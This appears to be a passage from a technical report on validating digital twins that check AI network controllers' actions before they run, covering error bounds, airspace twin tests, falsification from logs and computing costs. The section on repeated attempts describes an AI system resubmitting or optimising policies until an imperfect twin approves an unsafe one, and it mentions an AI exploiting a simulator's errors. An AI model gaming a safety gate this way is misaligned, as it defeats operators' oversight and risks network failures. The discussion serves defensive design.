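In a worst-case example, the real system has a 1% chance of failing at each step and the twin omits that fault. The twin then predicts no failures in 50 steps, but the real chance of at least one is 39.5%. Most errors do less damage. A cell that is slightly busier than predicted may return to the predicted load a minute later, and fresh measurements can correct the twin. But an operator who wants a guarantee that the prediction is within one percentage point over 50 steps, without such corrections, needs a twin that is accurate to within about 0.02 points at each step.

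The assumption must also hold in every state the policy can reach, including states the network has never been in, so an average error of 1% is not enough. The error here is the difference between the predicted and real probability distributions, not the percentage error in load. If the twin always predicts a load of 49% and the real load is always 50%, the prediction is off by only one percentage point, but the two distributions do not overlap, so the twin is 100% wrong by this measure.

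### A bound for policies trained in a twin

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in Agentic AI-based Wireless Network Optimization*, use a measure that treats near misses more sensibly. They consider controllers that learn by trial and error in a twin, scored by a reward such as total network speed. The mismatch between a real state *s* and a twin state *s*′ is

```
d(s, s′)  =  max over actions a of  { |R(s,a) − R′(s′,a)|  +  γ · W₁(P, P′; d) }
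```

*R* and *R*′ are the rewards for action *a* in the real network and the twin, and *P* and *P*′ are the probabilities of each next state. *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The formula uses *d* to measure how far probability moves, so two states are close if they lead to similar rewards later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

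Errors accumulate here too. If a network has only one state and its twin gets the reward wrong by one unit, then *d* = 1 + γ*d*, so *d* = 1/(1 − γ). *d* is therefore 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

From this measure Tao and colleagues derive a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

```
real shortfall  ≤  α × mismatch  +  β × shortfall in the twin
```

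where α and β are constants. Engineers can therefore improve the twin and the training separately, and estimate the worst result before deployment.

This bound limits lost reward, whereas the 50-step calculation limits the error in the predicted chance of an unsafe event. A policy could earn nearly the best possible reward and still sometimes leave the safe region, unless the reward heavily penalises leaving it. The mismatch is also the worst case over all actions. Tao and colleagues suggest collecting the data while the network runs on its default settings, but those settings may never produce the actions that a new policy would take. Zhang and colleagues add that the bound relies on samples collected in advance and does not account for errors observed while the system runs.

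Tao and colleagues make a good case against testing a twin part by part. A twin with an excellent radio model and a poor model of how people move may be worse for training than one with two mediocre models, because accurate signals are of little use if the phones are in the wrong places. Similarly, a neural network that learns to predict only the next step can do this well on its training data and still be wrong over many steps.

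The team tried the approach on one base station serving a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a phone that streamed live video. They collected 36 hours of data and built 120 candidate twins from neural networks that varied in size and amount of training. They report that using this measure to discard poor candidates greatly reduced the resources needed for training and testing without hurting performance on the real network. It is not yet known whether this works for many cells that interfere with each other.

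### Repeated attempts against one twin

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed policy. If an AI system instead submits a new policy after each refusal, a false approval becomes more likely, as the calculation with Aether's error rate showed. If a twin passes 5% of unsafe policies and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten unsafe policies is about 40%.

A safety margin helps less than one might expect. Suppose every policy the AI proposes would actually raise a cell's load to 52%, above the 50% limit, and the twin's errors are again independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table shows the chance that at least one proposal passes.

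| Attempts | No margin | 2-point margin | 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 74% |

A fixed margin allows for the twin's error on a typical policy, but a search selects policies that the twin overrates by an unusually large amount. Even resubmitting the same policy can get it past the check if each simulation uses a new random seed.

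Deliberate optimisation can lead to larger errors than these random attempts. When the twin underestimates the load for one policy, it probably does so for similar policies too, so a learning system that finds one such error can keep changing its policy in the same direction. The AI that cooled a simulated data centre with ever colder water may have done this, but nobody can tell without running the real plant.

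Updating the margin on real outcomes helps because the margin then grows each time the search gets past it. OpenTwin's long-run limit on misses holds even if an adversary chooses the errors, a protection that a fixed margin doesn't give. But the update has to use measurements of what actually happened, which is another reason not to trust acknowledgments.

Testing the final candidate policy on a second twin also helps, but that twin gradually becomes less useful too if the AI can retry after a policy fails on it.

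### Replaying flights over the UK

The simplest way to test a twin is to start it from a past situation, give it the actions people took, and compare its prediction with the record. The most thoroughly documented example is the airspace twin. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built it to train and test AI controllers, but no AI controls real aircraft through it.

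*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin was built. It covers the London Area Control Centre's 32 basic sectors, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. The team has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, with radar positions about every six seconds. A user can let an AI control one or more sectors while aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths.

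Controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or exactly when its pilot will respond, so the twin produces a range of possible flight paths. It starts from BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance, and adds corrections, learned from past flights, for thrust, drag and airspeed. A separate mode gives only the most likely path.

Pepper and colleagues compared that single prediction with a week of real flights from 1 July 2019. They chose descents because descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict, and the Boeing 737-800 because it is the most common aircraft in this airspace.

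| Average error for descending 737-800s | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

The twin is clearly better than BADA, but an error of 566 feet per minute is still large. If it lasted two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the minimum vertical separation of 1,000 feet. The test week also falls within July to September 2019, the period Keane and colleagues give for the predictor's training data, so a week from another year would have been a harder test.

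Keane and colleagues tested whether the range of simulated paths is realistic by comparing it with real descents that they had kept out of the training data. They report two measures. The first is the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions. For example, the twin's estimate of the share of aircraft that have finished descending by a given moment is off by up to 15.8 percentage points. The second is the Wasserstein distance, which is in the same units as the quantity being compared.

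| Descending 737-800s | Largest gap | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 15.9 points | 2.7 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part | 14.9 points | 4.5 knots |
| Rate of descent, upper part | 14.5 points | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent, lower part | 14.9 points | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to finish descending | 15.8 points | 32 seconds |

The team has not set a pass mark for these figures. For now, it judges them by whether the distributions look alike and whether the figures improve on those from earlier versions of its model.

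A further test did use error limits set by outside experts. NATS's training college has 31 practice exercises, and trainees had completed each one 32 times in the college's simulator, giving different clearances each time. Pepper and colleagues replayed those clearances in the twin and measured the distance between matching aircraft in the two simulations every six seconds. Instructors had advised that errors under 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average error was well below both limits in all 31 exercises.

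The varied clearances make this a useful test, since a twin that is right for one set of actions may be wrong for another. But each result is an average over all aircraft, moments and runs, which could hide a few large errors. Keane and colleagues recommend also finding the largest error along each flight. The reference was another simulator, whose code the team had, so the test shows that the twin copies that simulator well, but not how well either one matches real aircraft. Ko and Lin also have not yet compared their hospital twin with an independent physical reference.

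The twin has helped find weaknesses in AI controllers. In January and August 2025, human assessors marked two controllers on a version of the trainees' exam, with three half-hour runs each. The rules-based controller was unsatisfactory in all four skills in the first round and satisfactory in three in the second.

### An assurance case for the airspace twin

None of these results settles whether the twin is good enough. Keane and colleagues address that question with an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have used such arguments in safety-critical systems for decades. The top claim here is that the twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses, and eleven claims support it in four groups:

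| Part of the twin | Claims |
|---|---|
| Data | The data are relevant and representative; they are correct and intact |
| Virtual airspace | It represents the real airspace; it replays recorded flights accurately; it generates realistic new scenarios |
| Flight prediction | It matches the college simulator; its single predictions match real flights; its range of predictions matches the real uncertainty |
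| AI controllers | The connection to them is reliable; the twin can measure their performance; they can explain their plans |

For each item of evidence, the team records its assumptions and its reasons for choosing that test. For example, the team assumes airspeed is a good quantity to check, because the model learns it directly and it indicates how far the aircraft will travel.

The groups form a chain in which the team compares the data with the real world, the replay with the data, and the prediction with the replay. If a simulated aircraft starts its descent too early, the engineers can find out whether the cause is a bad record, a clearance the twin cannot represent or a poor prediction. But an error can pass down the chain. If the replay is wrong, a prediction can match it closely and still fail to match the real aircraft.

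The claim about new scenarios matters because storms and radio failures are too rare in the records for thorough testing. An LLM generates traffic from a written request, and software checks whether the traffic has the right number of aircraft, routes and crossings. The team requires a perfect score on these checks across ten artificial sectors with 2 to 30 aircraft, which GPT-5 achieved after receiving feedback on its mistakes. For more complex requests, the team plans to have human controllers rate the results.

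Keane and colleagues state that the twin is not yet assured. Their assurance case lists the evidence they need, and they have gathered only some of it. The case covers accuracy but not safety, so a live system would need further tests that deliberately look for failures. They leave open whether a regulator can approve the twin and an AI controller separately, since the two together may behave in ways that neither does alone.

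Keane and colleagues also report that European and US aviation guidance treats a model that keeps learning from live data as incompatible with current certification. This is a difficulty for systems like OpenTwin, because regular updates are the best protection against drift but also change the twin after it has been certified.

### Shadow running and checks after release

Project Bluebird plans what it describes as the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace, in which the AI would follow live traffic without controlling it. The project already has access to a live feed. Keane and colleagues say it must check the twin's wind errors, which may be larger than in the historical tests because a live twin has only the forecast, while those tests can use weather records that meteorologists have since corrected. They add that software has to raise an alarm when data arrive late or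 when traffic leaves the conditions that the twin covers.

A shadow trial can test the twin every time a human controller gives a clearance, because radar then shows whether the twin predicted the result correctly. As in a data centre, the trial can't test the twin's predictions for choices that the AI makes but nobody carries out.

After release, operators see the results of the actions that the gate approved but not of those it refused. Zhang and colleagues compared a twin's prediction with the outcome in simulation, using an energy-saving program that ran without a gate under bursty traffic. The twin predicted a saving of 14.1%, and the simulated physical network achieved 16.6%. They interpret this as a sign that the twin is cautious, but it may overestimate savings on other kinds of traffic.

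### Why past data can refute a twin but not certify it

A longer shadow trial would not be enough by itself. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) proves that even an unlimited record of past operation cannot certify a twin unless the engineer makes further assumptions.

Under one definition, a twin is correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its distribution of outcomes matches the real one. This is hard to test because records contain only the outcomes of the actions people took, and people may have chosen those actions for reasons that nobody recorded.

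Suppose that over 100 nights engineers put cell A to sleep on 80 of them, and the neighbour's load averaged 40%. On the other 20 nights they kept A awake because of a football match, but the log doesn't mention football. Had A slept on those nights, the neighbour would have reached 90%. The true average with A always asleep is therefore

```
0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90  =  50%
```

A twin that predicts 40% every night perfectly matches the record of what happened when A slept, but it will also allow A to be put to sleep during the next match.

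The record can still rule some twins out. Load always lies between 0% and 100%, so engineers can fill in the 20 missing nights with each extreme:

```
lowest possible average   =  0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0    =  32%
highest possible average  =  0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100  =  52%
```

A twin whose predictions average 55% must be wrong, whatever the engineers' reasons were. Twins that predict 40% and 50% both pass the test, although only one of them can be right. The range of passing predictions widens as the action becomes rarer. If A had slept on only ten nights, with the same average, the limits would be 4% and 94%, and the test would rule out almost no predictions.

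The economist Charles Manski published limits of this kind in 1990. Cornish and colleagues extend them to sequences of actions and to subgroups defined by what happened during the sequence, which can make the range much narrower. They reject a twin only when its average falls outside the limits by more than chance could plausibly explain.

"Causal Falsification of Digital Twins" applied its method to Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. It used 5% of the patients to choose hypotheses and the rest to test them. The 1,442 hypotheses concerned how 14 quantities respond to fluids and blood-pressure drugs in the first four hours. At least one hypothesis was rejected for ten of the 14 quantities. Pulse consistently underestimated blood chloride and skin temperature, and overestimated blood sodium and glucose. Developers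 can try to correct these errors, and doctors can treat those outputs with caution.

The results also show that comparing predictions directly with the record can mislead. In one pair of cases, the test rejected the prediction closer to the observed blood bicarbonate but couldn't rule out the one further from it.

Cornish and colleagues accept that some data do not have this problem. If a coin toss decides whether cell A sleeps, football cannot influence the choice. Engineers can also use the record safely if the recorded state and the action fully determine the next state, as may be the case in some physical and engineering systems. Packet forwarding comes close to this, so a record of routing changes is better evidence than a record of cells put to sleep.

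AI control can also avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons for actions, because a program may choose its actions using only logged measurements and random choices. Tao and colleagues' method makes a similar assumption, that the network responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This is reasonable if the recorded state includes everything that matters, but not if it omits something relevant, such as a football match. Even complete logs can't show the effect of an action that the program never takes.

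The argument only partly applies to OpenTwin's gate, because the gate's guarantee depends just on the outcomes of actions that ran. But live data can't show how many of the refused actions would have worked.

The falsification test assumes that the system will behave in future as it did in the data, and that the recorded histories are independent of each other. Independence is plausible for 11,000 patients, but less so for successive nights on one network. Passing many such tests justifies some trust in a twin, but only for actions that people took often enough to test.

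### Clean configurations and written tests first

Some network engineers think a twin is the wrong place to start. The blog post *Network Digital Twins Work Best in PowerPoint* (2022) answers a reader who wanted to copy part of a live network and test changes on the copy automatically. The post argues that if every device follows a clean design, a small laboratory with one example of each kind of device is enough. But most networks have grown haphazardly for years, so a sample has to include every odd configuration and may end up being the whole network.

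The post recommends standardising the services, cleaning up the configurations and making changes only in the standard form. The engineer also has to write the tests, because a copy of the network is useful only once the engineer has decided what to check. Testing a change in a virtual laboratory is still much better than deploying it untested.

The objection to sampling applies less to tools like Aether, which read the configuration of every device and so don't need a representative subset. But these tools also copy messy configurations, including old mistakes.

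The demand for written tests is better supported. Aether's AI agents write their own tests, and their overly broad test plans were a major cause of its false alarms. The airspace team has millions of flights to compare with its twin, but it can't judge whether the twin has passed until it decides how large an error is acceptable.

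## What the check costs in time and computing

A check is useful only if it finishes before the decision is due. An engineer planning a router change for next Tuesday can wait hours for the result, but a program that controls radio cells may have only 10 milliseconds.

### Time needed and time available

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenTwin's full simulator took about 123 seconds to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. Control programs at the faster level of an open radio network have between 10 milliseconds and one second to act, so a full run is at least 123 times too slow. OpenTwin's gate instead uses the short load-transfer calculation, which took a median of about 7.5 microseconds per decision. At that speed, it could compare more than 1,300 proposed actions in 10 milliseconds.

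Keeping the twin matched to the network also takes time. OpenTwin took 0.09 to 1.2 milliseconds to process each new report, including calibration and the drift test. The general-purpose forecasting model that equalled its accuracy took about 18 milliseconds per update, too long for the fastest loops.

With a gate this fast, the age of the data matters more. In the tests on a separate 5G stack, reports arrived once per second, so a decision made in microseconds could use measurements almost a second old.

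*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for slower decisions. An LLM turns an operator's request into goals for smaller control programs, and a simplified twin tests each command before it takes effect. The twin took 85 milliseconds per command on one workstation, not counting the time to send messages across a network. The LLM was slower, taking up to 0.85 seconds for 95% of requests. The paper reports no accuracy figures for the simplified twin, so speed alone doesn't make it a better choice than OpenTwin's simulator.

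Aether checks configuration changes, which usually allow much more time. It took 223 seconds on average in the benchmark, and 395 and 414 seconds in the replays of two past outages. Auge and colleagues describe the replays as taking about six minutes, though their figures are closer to seven. Running the test tools took 55% of the replay time, and LLM reasoning took the rest, mostly to look up facts about the network. Even if the LLM took no time, these checks would still have taken nearly four minutes, unless Aether ran some tests in parallel.

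| Check | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTwin's short calculation | 7.5 microseconds | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| Ghassemi and colleagues' simplified twin | 85 milliseconds | Seconds to minutes |
| OpenTwin's full simulation of eight seconds | 123 seconds | Too slow for the gate |
| Aether's replays | 395 to 414 seconds | Usually hours or days |

### How simulation time grows with the network

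Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula to 470 simulator runs, with 1 to 32 cells and 1 to 64 phones:

```
computing time per simulated second  =  K × T × cells^1.19 × phones^0.95
```

*K* depends on the computer and *T* on the type of traffic. Doubling the number of cells multiplies the time by about 2.3 (2^1.19), and doubling the number of phones multiplies it by about 1.9 (2^0.95). Doubling both multiplies it by about 4.4. The formula fitted well on four machines, with a median measured time 2% above the prediction. Memory stayed under 2.5 gigabytes at every size, so processor speed is the limit.

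The table applies the formula to the 123-second run. The last column covers the sleeping-cell policy's whole period, from 01:00 to 05:00.

| Network | Time to simulate 8 seconds | Time to simulate 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells, 6 phones | 2 minutes | 2.6 days |
| 8 cells, 12 phones | 9 minutes | 11 days |
| 16 cells, 24 phones | 40 minutes | 50 days |
| 32 cells, 48 phones | 2.9 hours | 220 days |

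Even for the smallest network, a full test of tonight's policy would finish after the policy had already run.

The check could also use more energy than the policy saves. If each of the four cells is a separate large site that draws 330 watts, putting three of them to sleep for four hours saves about 4 kilowatt-hours. Running the simulation for 2.6 days on a computer that draws 100 watts uses about 6 kilowatt-hours. The operator would save energy overall only by using the same policy for more than one night.

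Dividing the network can save time. By the formula, eight groups, each with four cells and six phones, together need only about 9% of the computing time of one network with 32 cells and 48 phones. Running the groups on eight machines cuts the wait for eight simulated seconds from 2.9 hours to two minutes. Liebsch and colleagues also suggest giving parts of a large network their own twins, which would exchange models with their neighbours. But when a cell sleeps, its phones may move to a cell in another group, so the groups need to overlap or exchange results, and both reduce the saving.

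Simulation time also affects how quickly a twin can recover from drift. The earlier estimate of about ten seconds to detect a change and rebuild the twin, nine of them reserved for the rebuild, came from a small test network. With four cells and six phones, a rebuild that had to wait for one full simulation run would take over two minutes. The twin would then be out of date about 3.4% of the time if the network changed every hour, and all the time if it changed every minute.

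### What a fast calculation leaves out

A packet simulator can show a queue that overflows for two seconds. OpenTwin's short calculation produces only one set of measurements for the period after the action, and its fixed rules for traffic and signal don't depend on where each phone is.

Nobody has measured how much accuracy the short calculation loses, because Zhang and colleagues do not compare it directly with the full simulator. The gate's safety margin widens with its errors, so the main effects of a poor calculation for the operator are refused actions and lost savings.

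An operator could measure the loss by rerunning some of the gate's decisions in the full simulator afterwards. At 123 seconds per run, one machine can do about 700 runs a day. That is less than 1% of the decisions of a gate that acts every second, but enough to reveal a common error, such as a load that is consistently four points too low. Rerunning decisions would not reveal errors that both methods share.

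Learned predictors are another fast substitute. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, quote an average error of 6.24% in the delay predicted by one such model. They draw no conclusion from it about the model's largest errors or its accuracy on unfamiliar networks. If the model predicts a delay of 19 milliseconds and the limit is 20, an average error is about 1.2 milliseconds, which is more than the 1-millisecond margin.

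Some shortcuts save computing time with almost no loss of accuracy, up to a point. *Ossim* (2026) describes a system that runs real software in virtual machines and keeps their clocks close together. In one test, two machines exchanged messages over a simulated link with a delay of 50 microseconds each way. Letting the clocks differ by up to 50 microseconds instead of 5 cut the computing time per simulated second from 0.715 to 0.160 seconds, while the measured round trip stayed near 118 microseconds. With looser limits, the round trip rose by 18 and then 35 microseconds, and the computing time hardly fell.

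The best setting was therefore about equal to the link's delay. Engineers can look for a similar point in their own twin by loosening one setting at a time until the predictions start to change.

### The cost of emulation

Emulators run real router software, so the computing power they need grows with the number of devices. Microsoft's CrystalNet, an early large-scale example from 2017, could start thousands of emulated devices in the cloud within minutes. To use fewer machines, its engineers emulated only part of the network, choosing its boundary so that the effects of a change would still spread correctly.

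Newer tools reduce computing in similar ways. *An experimental evaluation of satellite constellation emulators* (2026) compares programs that emulate large groups of satellites, where each satellite runs its own routing software. One of them, Celestial, suspends the virtual machines of satellites outside a chosen area. It used the least processor time of the tools tested, even though virtual machines generally need more resources than the containers some of the others use. The comparison covers processor time, memory and start-up time, which an operator would still have to convert into a price.

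Start-up time matters because the emulator has to create every device and configure every link before the first test. An operator who checks many changes can keep an emulated network running between tests, but then pays for the machines while they are idle.

The test itself can't be sped up much either. *OpenRASE* (2025), which emulates chains of network services, notes that an emulated experiment takes as long as it would on a real network, so testing four hours of a policy's operation takes four hours. Emulation is much faster than OpenTwin's packet simulator, but still too slow for trying hundreds of versions one after another.

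OpenRASE's developers also compared their emulator with the simulator ALEVIN on the share of service requests that a network could accept, and the results were identical. The emulator added information about processor use and delay, including small spikes on machines that were supposed to be idle. An operator who only needs to know whether the services fit could use the simulator, which takes fewer resources.

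### The cost of evidence about rare failures

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than one run in a thousand. If the failure rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure would be 0.999^*n*. The operator needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

```
0.999^n ≤ 0.05,    so    n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2
```

That means 2,995 runs without a single failure. At 123 seconds each, they take about 102 hours on one machine.

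| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without failure | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.3 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 43 days |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million | 11.7 years |

One failure doesn't prove that the rate is too high, but it raises the number of runs needed for the 0.1% target to about 4,740. Bad policies take far fewer runs to identify. A policy that fails in 5% of runs will first fail after 20 runs on average, or about 41 minutes. Most of the computing therefore goes into checking policies that turn out to be good.

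The check can be inexpensive, and many machines can share the runs because they are independent. If a rented machine costs 10 cents an hour, 102 hours of computing cost about $10, and 100 machines can finish in about an hour. For 16 cells and 24 phones, the same evidence costs about $200 per policy. An AI system that wrote 100 policies a day would need about $20,000 of computing a day.

The operator also has to define what counts as one run. Each run here covers eight seconds, and a four-hour night contains 1,800 such periods. If each period independently had a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure during the night would be 83%. To show a failure rate below 0.1% per *night*, the operator would have to simulate 2,995 whole nights, which would take about 21 years on one machine.

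The runs must also represent the conditions in which the policy will operate. Repeating one quiet night with different random seeds provides no evidence about how the policy will perform during a football match. Extra runs also cannot reveal a fault that the twin does not model, so even 2,995 passes are evidence only of how the policy behaves in the twin.

### Matching the check to the decision

Fully simulating every action would take too much time and computing, so Soldani and colleagues at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile propose three levels of checking. High-impact changes go through a digital twin. A faster learned model screens routine ones. Real-time control loops act without a separate check on each action, but within limits the operator has tested in advance.

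Under their rules, an action needs the twin if any of these conditions holds:

- It could affect parts of the network under different administrators.
- Software has no automatic way to reverse it.
- It is of a kind that the screening model did not see in training.
- A predicted quantity is closer to its limit than the screening model's margin of error.

Suppose the screening model predicts load to within 5 percentage points and the limit is 50%. If the predicted load after a cell-sleep action is 42%, the margin is 8 points, so the screening model can approve the action. If it is 47%, the margin is only 3 points, which is smaller than the model's possible error, so the full twin has to check it. This is a sensible way to ration computing because the slower check is used only when the fast answer is in doubt.

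The saving depends on how many actions still reach the twin. If the rules send a share *q* there directly, and the screening model passes on a share *p′* of the rest, the total is

```
p  =  q + p′ × (1 − q)
```

With *q* at 10% and *p′* at 5%, the twin checks 14.5% of actions. For 1,000 actions a day, that means 145 runs, which take about five hours in total at 123 seconds each. Soldani and colleagues use a million configuration decisions a day as an example of a national network. At the same rates, that network would need about 206 machines running all day, even if every check involved only four cells and six phones.

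These shares are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Soldani and colleagues have not tested the design. They point out that the kind of screening model they have in mind doesn't predict load or delay directly, so it needs another component to estimate them with a reliable margin of error. That component is unproven on networks.

One proposal is to monitor the screening model over its last 10,000 decisions and raise an alarm if it misses more than twice as often as allowed. If the allowed miss rate is 1%, more than 200 misses would trigger the alarm. A gate that acts every second makes 10,000 decisions in under three hours, but one that acts once a night takes about 27 years. Gates that act this rarely need either a smaller window or a full check of every decision.

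For real-time loops, the operator does the slow testing beforehand. In Ghassemi and colleagues' system, for instance, the LLM gives local programs a goal and limits, such as a maximum transmission power, and the programs set the radio parameters. The operator could test the permitted range in the twin before any program uses it. Three settings with ten values each make 1,000 combinations, which would take about 34 hours to test at 123 seconds each. The results hold only while the network stays much the same, so the operator has to repeat at least some of the tests after a major change.

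### When the twin is late or unavailable

A twin can crash, lose its data feed or take too long to return a result. In Ghassemi and colleagues' design, the system rejects any command the twin can't validate in time and uses a safe fallback instead.

Soldani and colleagues' system also refuses actions by default when part of the gate is unavailable. An action can wait for human review, but the system refuses it if nobody responds within a set time. Emergency measures that the operator has already tested, such as slowing traffic, isolating a device or cancelling stolen credentials, are an exception, because otherwise an attacker could block them by disabling the gate. The system limits how often it can use these measures and records each use as a serious incident.

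In *Agentic AI-RAN*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) prefer to keep the controller working if the twin fails or drifts too far. The controller then relies on live measurements, makes smaller changes and applies stricter limits. While the twin is working, it also tests responses to rare events, such as a sudden crowd or several cells failing together, so that the controller has those responses ready.

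In a simulation of 12 cells and 20 phones, He and colleagues tried their controller without a twin. Its absence had a moderate effect on average and a larger one in rare conditions such as sudden crowds. A twin is also likely to fall behind the network in those conditions, so an operator should expect to lose it when it is most useful. The experiment ran without the twin throughout, so it didn't test switching between running with a twin and running without one.

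The safest rule for sleeping cells depends on the action. Refusing to put another cell to sleep only uses more electricity, but refusing to wake one could leave its neighbours overloaded, so the operator should approve waking in advance and make sure it works without the twin. Smaller changes are harder to apply because a cell is either awake or asleep. The controller could instead put one cell to sleep at a time and wait for new measurements before choosing the next.

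### Data, tests and staff

Running a twin requires collecting and storing data. For example, 1,000 cells that each report 20 eight-byte measurements a second produce about 14 gigabytes a day. That is easy to store, but a record of every change in every connection would be far larger, so before building the data feed, the operator has to decide how much detail the check needs.

Existing systems can do part of this work. Aether can take its data from a network controller that already collects and standardises it, instead of querying each device separately. The twin also needs protection because, as Liebsch and colleagues point out, a complete copy of a network's configuration and state would be very valuable to an attacker.

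Building the models takes computing and expert time. At 123 seconds each, OpenTwin's 300 training runs would take roughly 10 hours, though they varied in size. The twenty or so runs that refine an estimate would take about 41 minutes at the same rate. Protogeros and colleagues reported that their coding agent cost $19 to $42 per run, which is one of the few published prices for maintaining a model. That price does not include the time engineers spend deciding which features to add and checking the result.

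Tests need maintenance too. Auge and colleagues found that experts had to check the reference answers for their evaluation repeatedly while preparing them, but they don't report the hours. Soldani and colleagues add that labelled examples for judging AI decisions have to change as the network changes. For software that an operator maintains itself, they regard keeping enough skilled engineers as the main constraint, because large cloud companies compete for the same people, but they give no staffing figures.

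False alarms may well take more time than the computing. At Aether's benchmark speed, checking 1,000 changes takes about 62 hours of machine time. At a 2% fault rate, Aether would wrongly block 518 good changes, and if an engineer needs 15 minutes to clear each one, that adds about 130 hours of skilled work.
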